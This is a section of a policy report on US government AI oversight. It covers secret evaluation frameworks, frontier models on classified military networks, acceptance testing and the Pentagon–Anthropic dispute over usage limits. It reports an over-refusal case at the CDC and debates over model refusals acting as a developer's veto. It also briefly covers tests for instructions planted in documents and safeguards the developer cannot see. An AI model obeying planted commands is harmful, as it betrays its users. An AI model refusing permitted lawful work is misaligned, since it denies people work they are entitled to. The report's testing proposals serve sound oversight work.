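If reviewers clear ten models in a row, the public sees ten releases and can't tell whether safe models passed a hard test or the test was so easy that any model would pass. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation is supposed to provide a second opinion on a developer's claims, and that this one can't because nobody outside knows who the evaluators are or whether they are any good. People can then attribute an approval to political favour or a refusal to a grudge, and officials have no evidence they can show to prove otherwise.

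Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, which have seen the rules, while smaller ones have to guess what they are. Open-weight developers are outside the framework and so escape its burdens, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer models they see as government-approved. A company that objects to its result also has little to base a challenge on, a point that Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* makes about classified decisions generally.

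The two cases conflict less than they seem to. The reasons for secrecy apply to the questions, the intelligence behind them and perhaps the threshold and the partners, but not to the definition of a covered model, the names of the agencies in charge, the timetable, or how a developer can contest a decision. The White House has not explained why those must be secret, and on the published record the critics have the better argument about them.

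### Ways of checking from outside

Inspectors general audit federal agencies from within. Those at the NSA and in the Energy and Commerce Departments can examine classified records and check whether testers followed their procedures and reported what they found. They are less able to judge whether a test was technically sound. The president can also remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week back in office. The August framework is especially hard for them to audit because several agencies share the work and the White House offices that coordinate it have no inspector general.

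Outside reviewers with security clearances could judge the technical quality of the work. Liu of the Federation of American Scientists models her proposal for federally funded research centres on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves commercial cloud services. Her candidates include MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have contracts with the Pentagon. Those contracts would let the scheme start quickly, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the reviewers would be independent of the developers though not of the agency whose work they review. The Commerce Department or Congress could pay for the reviews instead.

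Congressional briefings reach people with power over budgets, but the agency chooses what goes in them, and members can't discuss them openly afterwards. Committees would learn more from a list of every model tested, with dates and results, because they could notice what is missing. They have a better chance of getting one since the November elections, because incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and White House ties to industry, according to Lau and colleagues. The administration may resist subpoenas for White House records, and such disputes can take years.

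The easiest remedy, and the one an agency should choose if it can start with only one, is to publish the method and withhold the questions. CAISI did this with its own hacking exercises when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models' scores ranged from 32% to 71%, so readers can tell that the exercises are neither trivial nor impossible and that they separate stronger models from weaker ones. The NSA could publish similar scores for models already on the market without revealing the questions. It could also release old questions once they no longer matter, as examination boards do. Cleared reviewers would still be necessary, because readers can't tell from scores whether a test measures the right danger.

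### What an outsider can check

- **The system card.** Look for the name of the testing agency, the version tested and the dates. "We engaged with the government" is a weaker claim than "the agency tested this version".
- **NIST's list of evaluation reports.** Note the date of the newest one about an American model.
- **The court file.** The Protect Democracy case is Civil Action No. 26-3064, and a ruling could force out parts of the framework.
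- **Inspectors general's published work plans.** See whether any of them includes the testing of AI models.
- **A direct question to a member of an intelligence committee.** Ask whether the committee has a list of the models tested. A yes or no should give away no secrets.

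## Putting frontier models to work on classified networks

On 2 May 2024, a few weeks after NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, Microsoft launched a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that US intelligence agencies could use on Top Secret material. Testing and use have both continued since then, often with models from the same developers, but use has grown far faster. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had tried a frontier model on an unclassified work platform, and eight companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

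### The first services, in 2024

Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that Microsoft spent 18 months on its service and overhauled a supercomputer in Iowa for it. The service ran on a cloud not connected to the internet, and in theory about 10,000 people could use it. The model could read files but did not learn from them, so a secret in one user's question could not appear in an answer to someone else. It was already answering questions when Microsoft announced it, although the intelligence agencies had not yet tested and accredited it.

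Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced on 16 January 2025 that Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, was authorized for Top Secret work. Agencies could now use GPT-4o, which had been available to the public since May 2024, so accreditation apparently took eight months. The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the service for Secret data in early February. According to Phillips's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), the service then covered every classification level.

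Microsoft told Manson that no major language model had previously run fully cut off from the internet. But Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first AI company with frontier models on classified government networks. NNSA's tests of Claude probably came a few weeks before Microsoft's service, but that service has a good claim to be the first that staff could use for everyday work with classified information.

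Claude came into everyday use through Palantir. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI platform, in an environment supported by Amazon and approved for Secret data (Impact Level 6). The companies expected officials to use Claude to sort large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make faster decisions, while keeping the authority to decide. Their only performance figure came from an American insurer, which used 78 AI agents to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours. Unlike an insurer, which eventually learns whether it priced a risk well, an intelligence analyst may never find out whether a summary left out an important report.

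Meta opened its Llama models to defence users at about the same time, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*. Because Llama is an open-weight model, Meta was mainly giving permission to use it rather than providing a service, and its decision did not put a model on any classified network. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud became one place to run such models in January 2025, when it was approved for open-source models.

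### From special models to a platform for everyone

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. They can run in Top Secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), which cites a person familiar with the product.

The same month, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, which offered ChatGPT to federal, state and local agencies and custom national security models to a few of them. Its first deal was a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, partly for administrative work. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's award appears to be the June pilot counted again, so the combined ceiling is $800 million.

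Accounts differ on the type of deal. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* describes two-year Other Transaction Agreements, a flexible form of contract often used for prototypes. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes contracts under which the Pentagon orders work as needed. The contract papers concern prototypes, which fits the first description better. Either way, each company could earn at most $200 million. A defence official would not tell DefenseScoop whether the Pentagon had ordered anything yet.

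The prototypes became a classified programme only later. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the Pentagon negotiated amendments in early 2026 to put the companies' tools on its classified networks. OpenAI's amendment is dated 27 February.

Before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, agencies could use its models on classified information through Microsoft's cloud, and Los Alamos was running o3 on a classified supercomputer. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) calls the deal OpenAI's first classified work for the government, but it was only the first under the company's own Pentagon contract.

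GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for more than 3 million staff and contractors, according to *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile commentary from Savage Minds. The platform handles only unclassified work. Grok and ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

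| Date | Arrangement | Secrecy level | Money announced | Classified work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft's GPT-4 service | Top Secret | None | Yes, with accreditation still to come |
| November 2024 | Claude through Palantir and Amazon | Secret | None | Yes |
| November 2024 | Llama opened to defence users | Depends on the user's system | None | Only if a user installs it there |
| June 2025 | Claude Gov | Up to Top Secret | None | Yes |
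| June 2025 | OpenAI for Government | Unclassified at first | Pilot of up to $200 million | Not at first |
| July 2025 | Awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Prototypes | Up to $200 million each | Through later amendments |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil | Unclassified | None | No |
| May 2026 | Agreements with eight vendors | Secret and above | None | Yes |

### Who supplies classified networks in late 2026

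The War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) lists the eight vendors in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from 1 May 2026, as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first version had seven names, and Oracle joined later the same day, as Federal News Network reported.

The department calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", though Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly sell cloud computing and NVIDIA mainly sells chips. The eight companies together probably offer closer to four independent frontier models than eight.

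The evidence that a model is actually working on these networks is better for some vendors than for others, and it is good for OpenAI and xAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that users of Maven, a Palantir system that organises military intelligence, had tried recent versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Microsoft has made GPT-5.2 available in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to its *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*.

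The position of the intelligence agencies is less clear. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Sam Altman said in March that the NSA and similar agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the Pentagon contract. That limit probably doesn't apply to OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its own cloud.

Claude was the main model on the Pentagon's classified systems until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said the move to other vendors was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched "months ago". The department later told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

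Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian summary of a BBC report, gives a different account. The BBC's sources, including former officials and contractors, said that staff were still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations related to Iran until the week before. Maven's main functions may have moved while smaller uses continued. Either way, the Pentagon took most of a year to remove a model from a system built around it.

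### How a government version differs from the public one

A public chatbot may decline to work on a document marked Secret, because outside the government such a document is probably a leak. Analysts read such documents as part of their job, so Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists fewer refusals with classified material among the models' advantages, along with a better understanding of intelligence and defence documents.

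A developer can make such changes by training the model further, loosening the filters that screen questions and answers, rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), or granting a customer exceptions to its usage policy. A buyer should ask which of these the developer did. Earlier findings about what the public model knows still apply if the developer only loosened a filter, but testers need to measure the model's knowledge again if the developer trained it on new documents.

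Anthropic states that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. That is reassuring about the process, but a model that refuses less should score differently on any test that counts refusals. Outsiders cannot tell how narrow the reduction in refusals is unless Anthropic publishes those scores, or at least the subjects on which Claude Gov refuses less.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted a much broader change from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's spokesperson called the document a draft and said the company had rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later said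 it was not final.

Both sides had signed a separate paper on 6 February agreeing to a contract version with the same number, and the Pentagon had not marked the released document as a draft. The text that replaced the clause might settle the matter, but the government blacked out everything under that heading in the 27 February amendment. The papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for but weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean a model that does lawful military work without lecturing the user. ChatGPT's public version declined The Intercept's request to prioritise targets for air strikes, so a targeting officer could not use it for that task.

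The filters also depend on who hosts the model, so two analysts using the same OpenAI model could have quite different protection against misuse. OpenAI says it screens its Pentagon deployment itself, but in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud OpenAI has no access to questions or answers, so Microsoft or the agency would have to do any monitoring there.

### Who decides that a model is fit for the job

NSM-25 left it to the agency that wanted a model to judge whether the model was good enough for its work. AISI could report that a model was good at biology or hacking, but it could not know whether the model could summarise a week of intercepted messages well enough for the officer who read the summary, because only the agency had the documents and the people who could mark the answers.

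The drawback is that each agency can decide how much testing is enough. In the summer of 2025, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO how it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work, and declined to comment further. That is a reasonable answer for a prototype, which is built to find out whether something works. But the Pentagon has since moved tools based on the prototypes onto classified networks without publishing what the assessment found.

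Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the office had missed an easy chance to mention testing. He thinks confidence has to come from both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to repeat such tests. He also wanted to know whether the government had the models' weights. Anthropic replied that it doesn't share its models' weights.

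Khlaaf went further, arguing that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed and that the four models would probably fail the usual standards for systems that support critical military work. The Pentagon had also recently halved the office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new weapons and equipment work. Those standards exist for good reason, but they are too strict for a tool that drafts travel requests. Testing should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do, and the agency can judge that only after listing the intended uses.

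### What an acceptance test should contain

No official protocol for accepting a frontier model on a classified network appears to be public. A sound one would cover at least the following.

| What to test | How | A result that should stop or limit the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The installed copy | Run the same unclassified tasks on it and on the developer's own service | The installed copy is clearly worse |
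| Real work | Give staff old cases with known outcomes, some with the model and some without, and have experts mark the results blind | Staff finish sooner but miss more |
| Invented or missing facts | Check a sample of summaries line by line against the sources | Serious errors exceed the agreed limit |
| Refusals | Mix lawful requests from the job with requests that law or policy forbids | The model refuses the former or obeys the latter |
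| Planted instructions | Hide commands in documents that the model has to read | The model obeys them |
| Leaks | Ask for another user's material from an account with no need to know | The model reveals it |
| Human checking | Slip known errors into the model's drafts | Staff pass them on |
| Replacement | Move the work to another developer's model | The work stops for weeks |

The test sample has to be large enough to find rare errors. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its summaries, a test of 100 summaries has about a 37% chance of finding none (0.99^100). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 summaries without a serious error. An expert who can check 20 a day would need three weeks, so an agency that allows two days for acceptance can't show this with one expert.

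Small errors in routine administrative work can also accumulate and reach decisions about operations, Khlaaf warned. Suppose four offices in turn use a model to shorten a report as it moves upward, and each step has a 2% chance of introducing a serious error that nobody catches. The final version would contain at least one such error about 8% of the time (1 − 0.98^4), which testing a single step would not reveal.

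Acceptance also has to cover changes made after the purchase. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Hitler, which Khlaaf attributed to a change in the system prompt. A vendor can make such a change in minutes without touching the model's weights, so an agency that tests only when new weights arrive would miss it. The contract should require notice of every change to the prompt and filters, and the agency should keep a short set of tests it can rerun within a day.

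Someone other than the manager of the buying programme should set the pass marks before the test and have the power to reject the model. If a vendor wrote the test report, users got the model before it was tested, or no model has ever failed, the agency probably isn't doing useful acceptance testing.

### What is public about uses and results

The best-documented classified use is in Maven. According to the BBC's sources, analysts used Maven to open satellite images and drone footage, then gave the data to large language models to help identify targets and write summaries for their superiors. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" during the bombing of Iran. Harris and Cho also list operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses. Microsoft and the start-up Scale AI have also been building tools that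 draft operations plans for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

A developer may know little more than the public about how its models are used. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which Senator Warren's office sent on 2 July, criticises the Pentagon for telling Congress and the public so little about its use of these tools.

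None of these accounts includes an error rate. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. But he was in a lawsuit with Anthropic at the time, he may have been comparing new models with an older Claude, and analysts can easily prefer a faster model even if it is less accurate.

More is public about GenAI.mil, though all of that work is unclassified. The War Department counted 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in the first five months. That is between 15 and 75 prompts per person, or at most one every two days, so most users had tried the platform but didn't depend on it. The department also claimed the platform was cutting many tasks "from months to days" but gave no examples.

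Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September had different experiences. One had told their team not to bring in any work that they had not run through AI at least once. The other said that 20 minutes with a privately paid Claude account at home could match four hours on government systems. That official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, although the department had reported hundreds of thousands of them in May. Perhaps some staff have features that others lack. The home comparison is one person's estimate, but any agency could easily test it by timing the same unclassified tasks on both systems.

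### Whether a customer can also be a tester

The Defense Department buys frontier models, and the NSA, which is part of the department, tests them for danger. If NSA testers found that a model was alarmingly good at breaking into networks, they would want its developer to delay the release or add safeguards. Other parts of the department might want the model early and with few refusals, perhaps because of that ability. A military that relies on one supplier has even less reason to press a complaint. Michael called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake, though his worry was that the supplier might fall behind.

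The 2025 contracts made this worse by giving the companies a part in judging their own products. All four agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" for the Pentagon, which meant predicting the dangers of their own future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the companies had so far given little evidence for their forecasts. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues more broadly that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the military buys, tests and oversees technology they profit from.

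The contracts allowed the companies to receive the Pentagon's "benchmarks datasets". Developers can use these to make their models better at military work, which is presumably why the Pentagon offered them. Data used this way can't then serve as the acceptance test, so the Pentagon needs to hold back a separate set that no vendor has seen.

The argument for combining the two roles is that users find faults that testers miss. A red team of 20 people can't anticipate everything that a million staff will type, and an officer who relies on a summary has good reason to complain if it is wrong. A customer can also stop paying, which is a power CAISI lacks. The Pentagon's contracts provide for "iterative refinement" of the models on real problems, and OpenAI's amendment places company engineers with military units, where they can see failures as they happen.

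Users notice refusals and delays at once, but they may never notice that a plausible summary has left out the crucial sentence. Anthropic built Claude Gov from customers' feedback, and one of the improvements it advertised was fewer refusals, a fault that users readily report. An agency that relies on complaints will tend to get a model that refuses less often but is not necessarily more accurate. It can correct for this by having experts check a random sample of answers that nobody complained about.

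The argument is much weaker for dangers to the public. An honest analyst has no reason to ask how to culture a pathogen, so the government learns almost nothing from a million satisfied users about what a malicious one could get from a model. Testing for those dangers requires testers who gain nothing from the purchase. CAISI is closer to meeting that standard than the Pentagon is, though it belongs to a department that also promotes American AI.

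Having several vendors lets the Pentagon reject one model and keep working with another. It also means more testing, because each model needs its own acceptance test and each update needs a shorter one. If four developers each send a new version every three months, that is 16 rounds of testing a year for every important use. The office best placed to check the work independently has half the staff it had before the awards.

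## Disputes over what the government may do with a model

An agency may not be free to use a model for a job even if the model does it well. The government sets its own rules on use, which a president can change. The developer also limits what customers may do with its model through a usage policy, which they accept by contract. These two sets of limits rarely conflicted in 2024, but in February 2026 they conflicted over Claude, then the main model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

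### The government's own rules

On the day Biden signed NSM-25, the White House also published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It covered AI in national security systems, which are government computer systems for intelligence, military or classified work. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech
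- infer a person's religion, race or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

The framework also defined high-impact uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, or labelling someone a suspected terrorist. An agency could pursue these uses if it first assessed the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions, trained its operators and arranged human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement.

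These rules were looser than they appear. Several applied only where a judgement rested "solely" on one basis, so an agency could sometimes avoid them by adding another. The framework banned neither autonomous weapons nor large-scale analysis of data about Americans, the two subjects of the later dispute with Anthropic. Autonomous weapons came under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

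In June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that almost certainly covers the framework. The White House budget office and the committee that sets security rules for national security systems had until 3 September to write a new policy, which should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The civilian rules also require testing before high-impact uses, so some of the old precautions may return.

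Until then, the main limit in the memorandum itself is a ban on using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. It would not stop an agency from buying Americans' location records from data brokers and having a model combine them, if the agency's lawyers considered that legal. Hegseth also had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and must review it every year.

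### How developers' policies differ

Developers loosened their own rules over the same period. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept one on weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic began letting selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Meta, whose terms for Llama ban military use and espionage, made an exception for US agencies and their contractors that November. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, dropping a promise not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms.

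| Developer's rules | Military and intelligence work | Weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms for Pentagon users, January 2026 | Allowed, including offensive cyber operations | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI, public policy, October 2025 | National security work needs OpenAI's approval | No developing, buying or using weapons | No face-recognition databases without consent |
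| Google, AI principles from February 2025 | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban, but a general commitment to human rights |

A contract can override a company's public policy, so the table can't show which company is strictest with the government. For example, readers can't tell from OpenAI's public ban on weapons what it will allow a military customer to do. Anthropic's terms are public in this detail only because the company went to court.

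The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes how little Anthropic could do to enforce its policy. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring can't block anything. Anthropic therefore relied on the customer's promise to follow the policy. OpenAI has more to rely on than a promise because it screens its Pentagon deployment itself.

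### From the contract to the deadline

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, four months before it gave Anthropic a direct award. The two limits were in force throughout. Over the same period, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its government customers gave only positive feedback on its models.

The conflict began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

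Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection could disappear as models improve. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Because this argument is about what the law should be, a department that answers to Congress has more reason to resent hearing it from a supplier.

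Pentagon officials did not want any company to be able to veto lawful operations. Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a 4 December meeting that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If this is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

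Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a comment to a software vendor. The court record does not name the operation or explain what worried the executive. Amodei told the Pentagon before it took any action that Anthropic had no objection. (Al Jazeera reported that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).)

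On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier's products, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

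Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted his order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed about an hour later with the designation and a ban on any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

Hegseth signed the formal papers afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had written the four-page memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat.

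### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI's amendment for classified networks is dated the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI accepted the term "all lawful purposes" in the amendment, but its published account of the deal still listed three limits, one more than Anthropic had asked for: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The difference is who defines the limits. OpenAI's weapons clause applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it largely restates the government's own rules. OpenAI argued that the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, which would protect the company if the Pentagon later relaxed them. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount the remark,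 but the contract's wording does leave most of the judgement with the Pentagon.

Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had ever raised the same concerns. The eight companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks presumably accepted the lawful-use term, because his January memo requires it.

### Two laws and two courts

The government relied on two statutes with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

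| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

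Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond the statute. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but unrebutted evidence showed that it can't, because a deployed model doesn't change and Anthropic has no access to it. The government then argued that a future model might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that this is true of every AI model. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors.

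In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. In his view, Anthropic manipulates a product by training restrictions into its models. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The majority saw no retaliation because the Pentagon had acted over a refused contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

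Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The court's reasoning supports that warning, since nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

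The courts' factual disagreement matters most to anyone who tests models. Judge Lin found that the two limits existed only on paper, while Katsas thought that Anthropic could and would enforce them by training. They can both be right, because Anthropic can't change a copy that the Pentagon already has but could train the next version to refuse. The appeals court pointed to past cases in which Claude had refused government users. The government repeatedly cited one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

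Testing can settle part of this dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Such tests would catch a model that refused a whole class of military tasks, but they could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, which is a reasonable concern for a weapon system. That concern applies equally to OpenAI's and xAI's models, so it is a reason to test more, not to single out one supplier.

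On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later the request was still undecided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018, though three rulings are a small sample.

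Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It still raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, so the part that remains in force has not severely damaged the company.

### What happened to Claude and to the tests

The Pentagon ordered Claude removed from all its systems within 180 days of 5 March, or by 1 September, but the removal took longer. Contractors still have to keep Anthropic's products out of their Pentagon work, even though the California ruling struck down the broader ban.

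The orders also affected NNSA, which in the first days of March told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The court record doesn't show whether these covered the red-teaming. Offices of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products from their systems too, but CAISI's testing agreement with the company remained in place.

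By April the government wanted Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. After Anthropic briefed officials on it, news outlets reported that the NSA was starting to deploy it. At the same time, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was removing Claude because it considered the model a security risk. Both decisions could make sense if the concern was only about weapons that depend on Claude, but Hegseth's directive was not limited to those weapons.

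### The vendor clauses of NSPM-11

Three months after the designation, President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that military personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

This may ban only remote switches and silent updates, in which case a static model on a classified network would already comply. But "prevent use of" could also cover a refusal that the developer trained into the model, or even a usage policy. Because the wording doesn't settle which is meant, and a developer that guesses wrong could lose all its national security work, an agency should write its own interpretation into each contract.

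Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. There is no definition of a pattern and no procedure for disputing one. A single refusal to sign a contract term shouldn't qualify, since a company that never signed has broken no promise, but an official could describe months of negotiation as repeated conduct.

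An agency head can grant a waiver of up to one year, and the White House lists "test and evaluation arrangements" among the permitted reasons. This is an improvement on the February order, which had no exception for testing. But the waiver is optional, and the agency head must personally report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. If NNSA's waiver lapsed during a test, the testers would have to stop. CAISI's testing is probably at less risk, because its agreements supply models for testing and not for use in national security systems.

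### Elected control and the right to refuse

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's money or change the law, but nobody elects a company's chief executive. If suppliers may add limits to lawful operations, what a soldier's tools can do will depend on which company won the contract, and could change if that company changes its mind. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. A supplier also sees only part of any operation, so it may object to a strike without knowing the intelligence behind it.

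This argument is stronger once the military depends on a model than before a contract is signed. A company that states its limits at the start isn't deceiving anyone, and the Pentagon used Claude for almost a year under terms it had accepted. The argument also depends on someone outside the department being able to check what "lawful" means. In classified work the department's own lawyers usually decide that, often in secret, and citizens who never learn of a surveillance programme can't sue over it or vote against it.

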